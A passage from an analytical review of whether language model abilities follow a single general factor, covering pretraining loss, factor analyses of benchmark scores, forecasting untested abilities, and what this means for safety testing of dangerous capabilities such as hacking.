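| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

At this stage, the models with lower loss were more accurate, as the correspondence predicts. But after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the two models with higher loss did noticeably better on those problems than the model with the lowest loss. The model with a weight decay of 0.3 did best.

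Stronger weight decay also made features such as a text's topic easier for simple classifiers to detect in a model's internal activity. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make better use of such well-organised information, but they have not shown that this causes the improvement. The group contained only four models, and no group had more than ten or eleven, which is too few for a correlation between loss and later performance to mean much. In at least one case, the correlation changed sign when the researchers left out a single model. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that lower loss does not guarantee better results after fine-tuning.

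Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made no difference, but they compared only two values, 0.033 and 0.1, and did no fine-tuning. Both findings can be right, because two models with equal loss may perform similarly now but still differ in how well they learn from the same further training. For a model that developers intend to train further, how readily it learns would then be a second dimension that loss doesn't measure.

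### Loss as a public measure of progress

These limits matter for the most prominent current use of loss. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of OpenAI's base models (pretrained but not trained further) on a fixed set of the company's own code kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

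Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining is still producing better models, contrary to the view that its gains had run out. The record supports that conclusion well, because every model was tested on the same held-out code.

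This record is not enough to link a particular loss to a particular ability. OpenAI has released models over four years, and their training text has almost certainly changed in that time, so the record may combine models whose abilities improved differently as their loss fell. The mathematics results at 0.76 come from one model. Another model, trained on a different mixture of text, could reach the same loss on the same code and be much better or worse at mathematics. According to OpenAI's post, reasoning step by step before answering also does not lower a model's perplexity, so teaching a model to reason can make it much more capable without changing the loss of its base model.

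Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures of progress. He also quotes a commenter who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for agreements to pace AI development but prefers it to counting computation. Much recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which shows up in loss but not in a count of computation. Comparing developers by loss would require a shared set of text that none of them had trained on, which rules out OpenAI's private code. Even then, two developers with equal losses would have trained on different corpora, so regulators would still need to test each model for the abilities that concern them.

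## Whether finished models differ along one general factor

Researchers have compiled tables of test scores with one row for each finished model and one column for each benchmark. In these tables, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A common explanation is a general factor, an inferred ability that contributes to every score. This explanation resembles Choshen and colleagues' proposal that learning is one-dimensional, but either could be true without the other.

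Suppose every model learns thousands of small skills in its own random order, and each benchmark tests 100 of them, with no overlap between benchmarks. A third of the models have learned 10% of the skills, a third 50% and a third 90%. Each model's score on any benchmark will be close to the share of all skills it has learned, so any two benchmarks will correlate at about 0.99. The scores will have an almost perfect general factor, even though each model learned the skills in its own random order.

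Models can also learn in the same order during pretraining and diverge afterwards. If one developer then concentrated on computer code and another on images, their models would finish with different strengths. And if all the models in a table had reached nearly the same point on a common path, they would differ little in overall progress, so most of the differences between their scores would come from small specialisations and noise.

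### From one factor to eight

The first large study was *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; journal version 2024). Ilić and Gignac took scores from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of its 3,862 entries were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 models. The 12 tests they used covered knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

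Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities, borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four gave no usable solution. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but one factor reproduced the correlations poorly, and two did only slightly better. They settled on a general factor that affects all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. The general factor in this version accounts for 65.6% of the variance. This version fits much better, but they added parts of it after seeing where simpler versions failed, so it needs checking on new language models.

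The correlations in the table average 0.73, but they differ by type of test. The seven tests of language, common sense and knowledge correlate with one another at 0.91 on average, but with the five mathematics tests at only 0.64. This isn't evidence of a separate mathematical ability, because the mathematics tests also correlate with one another at only 0.64. That figure may be low because most of them have only 29 to 53 questions, which makes their scores noisy. Much of the general factor's strength therefore comes from tests that are nearly interchangeable. Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and three of those correlate with one another at 0.98 or more.

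An earlier and much smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. It covered 29 models, with 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and 34 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. According to Kearns, three factors fit the scores poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with fewer models than tasks.

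Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so a general ability could underlie all three factors. If so, "three factors" and "one general factor" can both describe the same table, at different levels of detail.

The language modelling factor reflects how well models predict ordinary text, which is what loss measures. Among the OPT models, which all trained on the same text, average accuracy followed perplexity closely. The 29 models came from different developers, and we would expect a much looser relation among them if each training corpus has its own path. The correlation of 0.43 is consistent with this, but it is a rough estimate because there are so few models.

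Later studies disagree on the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues (2026) reported eight, while Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) reported one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading (the correlation between its scores and the factor) above 0.76.

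A factor this strong still leaves room for large errors, as does a correlation of 0.9. If the factor explains 75% of the variance on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a prediction from it would typically be off by 10 points. On a benchmark with the same spread but a loading of only 0.76, the prediction would typically be off by 13 points.

### One scale for 179 models

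Some researchers assume a single dimension because it is useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models from different years that had never taken the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that a complete table would contain, and fitted this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

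C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula is like an item response curve for a whole benchmark, without the allowance for guessing. Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's original GPT-4 at a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, the predicted scores are 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

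Ho and colleagues did not test whether one number is enough. They chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that capability has several dimensions. The fit gives some indirect support for using one number. Predicted scores explained, on average, 71% of the variance in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for benchmarks with more than 40. These figures appear to use the same scores as the fitting, so they probably overstate how well the method predicts scores.

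The prediction errors also differ by developer, which would be unusual if they were random. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability number and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham used much the same data to look for a second dimension in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first principal component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. The second explained barely more variance than it would in random data. Its weights were high for tests of computer use and office work, and negative for tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored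 highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues summarise this component as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. That is a little loose, since the largest positive weights are on computer use and office tasks, not coding benchmarks. The component's size is weak evidence that it is real. The division by developer is better evidence, because it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. Missing scores make the whole analysis less certain, because Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which tends to reinforce patterns already in the table.

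Burnham gives two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so any developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table, just as random orders of learning did in the example with thousands of skills. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

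### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting different quantities.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
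| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |

Shared variance excludes variance specific to a single test, so a factor explains a larger share of it than of the total variance. The 72% that Kearns reports is therefore not comparable with the 75% in the row above.

The number of models affects how small a factor parallel analysis can detect. For a table of random numbers with n models and p tests, the largest eigenvalue is approximately

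(1 + √(p/n))²

This gives a random value of about 4.3 for 29 models and 34 tests, but only 1.1 for 4,395 models and 19 tests, so a modest factor can be detectable in the larger table but not in the smaller one. A strong first factor also makes a second hard to detect. In the table of 156 models, a second factor would need more than half of the remaining variance to exceed the random value. As with Zhu's benchmarks, keeping only one factor there does not show that a second would be useless.

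The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any statistical rule. Suppose that models have two unrelated abilities. If nine of ten tests measure the first ability and one measures the second, the first component will explain 90% of the variance. If five tests measure each ability, it will explain only 50%, even though the models are the same. Burnell and colleagues could find a language modelling factor because HELM included tests of predicting text, and Burnham could find a weakness in vision because his table included tests with images.

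Benchmarks from different fields correlate strongly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. But developers know these benchmarks and try to do well on them, so less familiar tests might behave differently. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, completing a grid of patterns in an image, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for that test could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is a reason to try more unusual tests but not yet evidence of a separate ability.

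The range of models in the table has a large effect too. Let G be the standard deviation of models' general level and S the standard deviation of their particular strengths and weaknesses on each test. If these strengths are unrelated, two tests correlate at

r = G² / (G² + S²)

When models' general level varies by 20 points (G) and their specific strengths vary by 10 (S), the correlation is 0.80. If a researcher keeps only the best models, so that G falls to 5 points while S stays at 10, the correlation drops to 0.20. Predictions from the general level miss by about 10 points in both cases, because S is the same.

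The comparison with people is hard to interpret. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have the stronger general factor partly because the models' tests are longer and more reliable. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. But the models also varied very widely in ability. On the US history test, the mean was 65%, the median was 79% and the standard deviation was 31 points, which suggests that many models were close to guessing while many others did well. Almost any two tests will correlate in a sample like that, and human samples seldom vary so much.

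### Model size as a common cause

The number of parameters is an obvious candidate for the general factor. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and that alone would make the tests correlate. In the sample of 591 models, the general factor correlated with size at 0.54. Scores on the factor rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns examined this explanation in a later version of the same leaderboard, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard factor analysis with five factors, the largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

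To remove the influence of size, Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The remainders correlated at 0.48 on average, down from 0.64 for the original scores.

The formula for a partial correlation shows why the drop is about this large. If r is the correlation between two tasks and size explains the same share q of the variance in each, the correlation among models of equal size is

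(r − q) / (1 − q)

Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance on Kearns's tasks. With q at 0.30 and r at 0.64, the formula gives 0.34/0.70, or 0.49.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for size and not a real ability, but the results support a weaker conclusion. Most of the factor remained after the correction. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a total of 19, or from about 62% of the variance to 49%.

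What survived may still reflect scale, which includes more than the number of parameters. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, and the one trained on more will probably do better on most tasks. Near-duplicates could also contribute, because when many entries are variations on a few original models, the strengths and weaknesses of those originals count many times. Kearns kept nearly every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac discarded most of theirs, and the leaderboard's 4,576 entries represented only 64 architectures.

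Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in an analysis that corrects for size, but this seems to be because the analysis also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With both changes, the two largest factors explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. With only the transformation, the shares are almost the same, at 41% and 37%. Analysts can also rotate a set of factors, which redistributes the variance among them without changing how well they fit, so a figure like 72% depends partly on the choice of rotation.

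The three largest factors in Kearns's preferred model look like stages. Scores on the first, which covers tasks such as counting objects and reading dates, begin to rise in fairly small models. Scores on the second, which includes detecting sarcasm and judging causes, rise later. The third involves keeping track of a sequence of events and appears mostly in the largest models. If all models acquired these tasks in the same order as they grew, their scores would follow a single curve, which factor analysis would count as several factors. The number of factors therefore doesn't settle whether the sufficiency claim is true, since the claim could hold with five factors or fail with one strong factor.

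The general factor may merely reflect the number of parameters, which matters for anyone asking whether models have something like human general intelligence. It doesn't matter for predicting one score from the others, as long as the scores continue to rise together in new models. A developer could break that relationship by making a small model unusually good at one task, for instance by training it on that task.

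### What the first component leaves over

To tell whether the variance a general factor leaves unexplained is noise, researchers have to compare it with the measurement error in the scores, which few benchmark studies report. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, though not on a standard benchmark. They asked 14 open models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters to label texts by criteria such as whether a joke has a set-up and a punchline, or whether a story's invented world is coherent. A model's score on each of the 950 criteria was how closely its labels agreed with the consensus of the other models, corrected for inconsistent labelling.

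The first principal component explained 80% of the variance, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the data. This is a very strong general factor by the standards of the benchmark studies. The component was also easy to interpret, because a model's score on it correlated at 0.95 with its accuracy on a separate set of 240 simple questions that a program could check.

Even so, predictions from that component alone missed by 0.082 on a scale where 1 is roughly perfect agreement, while the median measurement error was 0.027. The misses were three times as large as noise would produce. The ratio R, which should be close to 1 if the sufficiency claim is true, is about

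(0.082 / 0.027)² ≈ 9

Only about a ninth of the squared error that remains is noise, so most of it reflects real differences between the models.

A second number would have added little, since the second component explained just 5% of the variance. The other 15% was spread over up to 11 further components, averaging little more than 1% each. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the remainder consists of many small differences rather than a second kind of capability. One model might be unusually good at judging punchlines and another at judging sources, with no broader pattern connecting the two.

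The second component may simply reflect a bend in a path that all the models share. It mainly separates criteria on which models stop improving as they become more capable from criteria on which they keep improving, and a single curved path would produce such a component. The many small components are harder to explain this way, because the variation from a smooth bend would be concentrated in the first few components.

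Some features of the study could have affected the 80%. It covers only 14 models, including some weak ones, so general ability varies widely for such a small sample, which favours a large first component. The scores also measure agreement with other models rather than correctness. If most models misread a criterion in the same way, they score high on it, and a model that reads it correctly scores low.

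## Predicting abilities that have not been measured

A general factor leaves out many small differences between models, but it may still be good enough for a rough forecast. Developers and regulators often have a new model's scores on a dozen standard benchmarks and need to predict how well it would do at something no one has tested it on yet, such as exploiting flaws in software.

If other models have already taken a test, a researcher can plot their results against their overall scores, fit a curve and use it to predict a new model's result. If no model has taken the test, there is no curve to use, and a high overall score may suggest that the new model will do better than its predecessors but not whether it will succeed 5% or 95% of the time.

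### Two assumptions behind the curve

Predicting a model's untested ability from a curve assumes that the ability lies on the same axis as the overall score, so that models with equal overall scores are about equally good at it. Researchers can check this assumption on other models that have been tested on that ability. It holds fairly well for many standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models hardly correlated with the benchmark average.

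The prediction also depends on the new model resembling the models used to draw the curve. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 models differed in having targeted training text, and one of them scored about 40 points above its prediction on fronted reflexives. Similarly, if every model used for the curve scored between 40% and 70% overall, the curve gives little guidance about a model that scores 90%.

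When the ability does not lie on the axis, the points scatter widely around the curve, so a researcher can see that predictions will be poor. But when the new model is unlike those used to fit the curve, the prediction can be badly wrong even if the curve fits closely.

### From benchmark scores to a forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned this kind of prediction into a general method. Researchers had usually forecast abilities by training several sizes of one model and extending the trend, which is expensive and yields only a few points. Ruan and colleagues used models that other people had already trained:

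1. They collected scores for 77 base models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of related models of different sizes.
2. They ran a principal component analysis on the table. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%, so they described each model by three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃. These roughly reflect general ability, reasoning and programming.
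3. Within each family, they related each component to training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The relation was close to a straight line, S = θ × log C + ν, where θ and ν are constants for that family.
4. They took a task outside the eight benchmarks and fitted a logistic curve to the results of the weaker models.
5. They used the curve to predict the results of stronger models from their three components.

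In most cases the fitted curve had the form

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

where a and the three weights b are constants for the task.

The prediction does not require the link to compute in the third step, so the method also works for models whose developers keep their compute secret. The link is there to justify pooling the families. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute. They express the assumption that new models resemble old ones as an equation in which the same three numbers always lead to the same result on the task.

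The method uses more than one dimension. As compute grows, each family moves along its own straight line through a three-dimensional space, much as each training corpus seems to give models their own path as their loss falls. The formula combines the three components into a single number, but with different weights for each task. For two tests of models working as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, it gave the programming benchmark a large weight, which a model's average over the eight benchmarks would not reflect.

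An invented example shows how the method can predict a sudden improvement. Suppose that only S₁ matters, that its weight is 2, and that a is −6.

| S₁ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 88% |

The models are evenly spaced on the logistic scale, so the first two are enough to predict the others, even though someone who saw only those two might think the task was almost out of reach. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the weak models' scores. If the second model had scored 8% instead of 12%, the same calculation would predict 66% for the fourth model instead of 88%. It therefore helps to have dozens of models instead of two.

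### How the forecasts have fared

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and tested them on 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The curves predicted the 30 models' results much better than training compute did. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit and left out the mathematics benchmark, because including it would have made the prediction too easy.

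They also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They set aside only the top tenth of the models to test these predictions, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one of the two agent benchmarks and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions succeeded, but with so few models this could be luck.

The strongest evidence comes from Ruan and colleagues, who published their curves in May 2024 and then checked them against models released later. By September they had 20 new models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the forecasts for the four tasks remained accurate. Because they published the curves first, they could not adjust them to fit the new results. But the test covered only four months, and the new models were base models like those used to fit the curves. No outside group seems to have checked the same forecasts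 since.

Later work supports the general approach more than these curves. Ho and colleagues tested whether a model's position on their capability scale predicts its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so the aggregate scale usually predicted time horizon better than a single benchmark did.

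The logarithm makes this result look more precise than it is. According to the fitted line, an increase of 0.1 in capability multiplies the time horizon by e^0.369, or about 1.45. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart in capability, so a capability error of a tenth of that distance changes the predicted time horizon by almost half. Capability and time horizon have also both risen from year to year, which inflates their correlation.

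### A single index on a leaderboard in 2026

Zhu ran a more direct test on current models, using data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores, of which 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks used in the test.

Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of professional work products, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests operating a computer through typed commands, τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, reasoning over long documents and following instructions.

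Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. The simplest aggregate was their average. The alternative was three factors, which Zhu re-estimated for each group of models used for fitting so that the models being predicted did not influence them. The table averages the results over the four work benchmarks. Its last column converts the errors to points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15.

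| Information used for the prediction | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained | 95% range on the example benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% | ±22 points |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% | ±14 points |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% | ±13 points |

Predictions from the average have a 95% range of 1.96 × 0.474, or about 0.93 standard deviations either way, assuming normally distributed errors. If the prediction for a model is 60 points, its real score could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74. Without any information about the model, the range would be ±29 points, so the average cuts the uncertainty roughly in half. Some of the remaining error is presumably noise in the benchmarks, but Zhu did not estimate how much.

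These errors are probably smaller than they would be for an unfamiliar ability. The predictors still included the other three work benchmarks and Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to Terminal-Bench v2.1. The same model could also appear in both the fitting and testing data under different settings. The study covers models that existed in July 2026, so it doesn't test forecasts for later ones.

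The choice of aggregate also affects how much variance is explained. When Zhu used only the first of the three factors, it explained just 11%. General ability is spread across all three factors, so the first is probably a poor substitute for an overall score, even though it accounts for most of the variance that the benchmarks share.

### One factor, but more than one useful number

By the usual rule, the table of 96 configurations contains one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data would reach. However, three factors predicted the work benchmarks better than the average did, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Repeating the analysis with only one setting for each of 89 models gave nearly the same result.

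These findings are compatible. As in other tables with a strong first factor, parallel analysis could hardly have detected a second factor, which would have had to account for almost two thirds of the remaining variance. But extra information can improve a prediction even if it accounts for little of the total variance.

Suppose that twelve benchmarks all depend heavily on general ability, which explains 81% of the variance in each. Two of them also depend on a second ability, which explains another 12% of the variance in those two. The second eigenvalue would then be only about 0.3, and parallel analysis would keep one factor. If scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, predicting a model's score on either of the two from its exact general ability would typically give an error of 6.5 points. Also using its score on the other would reduce the typical error to 5 points.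 This removes about 40% of the squared error, even though the second ability barely affects the correlations in the table as a whole.

In Zhu's data the practical gain is much smaller, since the 95% range on the example benchmark narrows by only about one point. The gain also depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether their scores exceed certain cut-offs, the three factors did much worse than the average, raising mean squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other.

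The reversal may reflect the properties of decision trees more than those of language models. Trees need a lot of data, and splitting 96 configurations on three inputs leaves few in each group. Trees also predicted less well than the linear methods when both used only the average. But Zhu fixed only the hypotheses before seeing the data, and chose the best-fitting method afterwards. The result is reasonable evidence that these benchmarks contain more information than their average, but it only weakly indicates how much more.

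With the linear method that fitted best, three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-work benchmarks better than the average did, so their advantage on the work benchmarks doesn't point to a separate ability for paid work. Individual models could still score far from their predictions. On GDPval, a version of Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, which would be 17 points on the example benchmark.

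### Level on an index, apart at work

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its Capabilities Index with their performance on its own staff's work. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results for six models on tasks that Epoch does regularly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

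In the same comparison a month earlier, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Their index scores were also close, at 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Predicting equal results at work from these index scores would have been right in October but wrong by 17 points in November.

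The October test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which limits what we can conclude from the gap. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would be a little over twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

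Lee's separate indices for two fields are further evidence that the overall index combines different profiles. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. An employer choosing a model for programming would have done better to look at the programming results than at the overall ranking.

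### Taking hacking material out of the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to hold back one of a model's abilities while improving the others. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and reports gains in every domain. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it tried to limit the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

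Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real flaws in software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

A defender of the one-dimensional view can point out that hacking improved greatly even though Moonshot had removed material to prevent this. The score rose by 47.7 points, 83% of the 57.2 points it would have risen without the removal. General progress in coding and in working through long tasks seems to have improved hacking too. Extrapolating from that progress would have predicted the released model's score much better than assuming that the removal would keep it near K3's level.

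The same figures also support the opposite view. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. If general coding ability stayed the same, the two versions of K3.1 Pro would have had nearly equal overall scores but hacking scores 9.5 points apart, and no single curve from overall score to hacking score could have predicted both.

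The evidence for each side has a gap. Moonshot says it kept general coding skills, but the reported figures don't include the uncut version's scores on other benchmarks, so the cuts may have lowered those too. K3.1 Pro started from K3 and probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking, so the 81% doesn't show how well a generally capable model would do if it had never read about cyberattacks. To find that out, a developer would have to remove the material before pretraining and compare the two versions on a wide range of tests.

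### What this means for safety testing

An aggregate score is useful for deciding what to test first. If a new model scores well above every model tested for some dangerous ability, the old results are out of date and testers should repeat the test on the new model soon. K3.1 Pro's general gains were a good reason to test its hacking, regardless of what Moonshot had removed from its training. A false alarm would lead to only one unnecessary test.

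Using an aggregate score in place of a test is riskier. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a dangerous task. Scores on the task have a standard deviation of 15 points, and predictions are as accurate as those from Zhu's average, so the typical error is about 7 points. A model with a predicted score of 40% would still have about an 8% chance of scoring above 50%. To bring that chance below 1%, the predicted score would have to be under about 33%.

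Even a 1% risk may be too high when there are many abilities. If a developer skips 20 tests, each with a 1% chance that it would have shown a dangerous result, there is an 18% chance that at least one would have, assuming the errors are unrelated. This is plausible if models differ mainly through many small, separate strengths, as Spangher and colleagues found.

These calculations apply only to models similar to those used to fit the curve. Testers should measure the ability directly if the developer has added or removed training material related to it, since this can change one ability without much effect on the average score. They should also measure it if the model has a new design or a new kind of training, if its overall score is outside the range of earlier models, or if no earlier model has been scored on the test. Direct measurement is also needed when the result will be used as evidence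 that the model is safe, because even a good prediction misses whatever is peculiar to that model.

Testing only the released version of a model that anyone can download is not enough, because other people can train it further and its present scores may not predict how quickly it would learn. Moonshot's uncut version gives a rough idea of what someone might restore to K3.1 Pro by training it on the missing material. A tester could check this directly by doing that training and repeating the hacking test.

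Testing some models directly also improves later predictions. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same forecasts as all 47 models they used for fitting. A group with a new test for a dangerous ability could therefore run it on a dozen existing models, fit the curve, and check how far each new model's score is from it. If models from one developer kept scoring above the curve, the group would know not to rely on the curve for that developer's next model.
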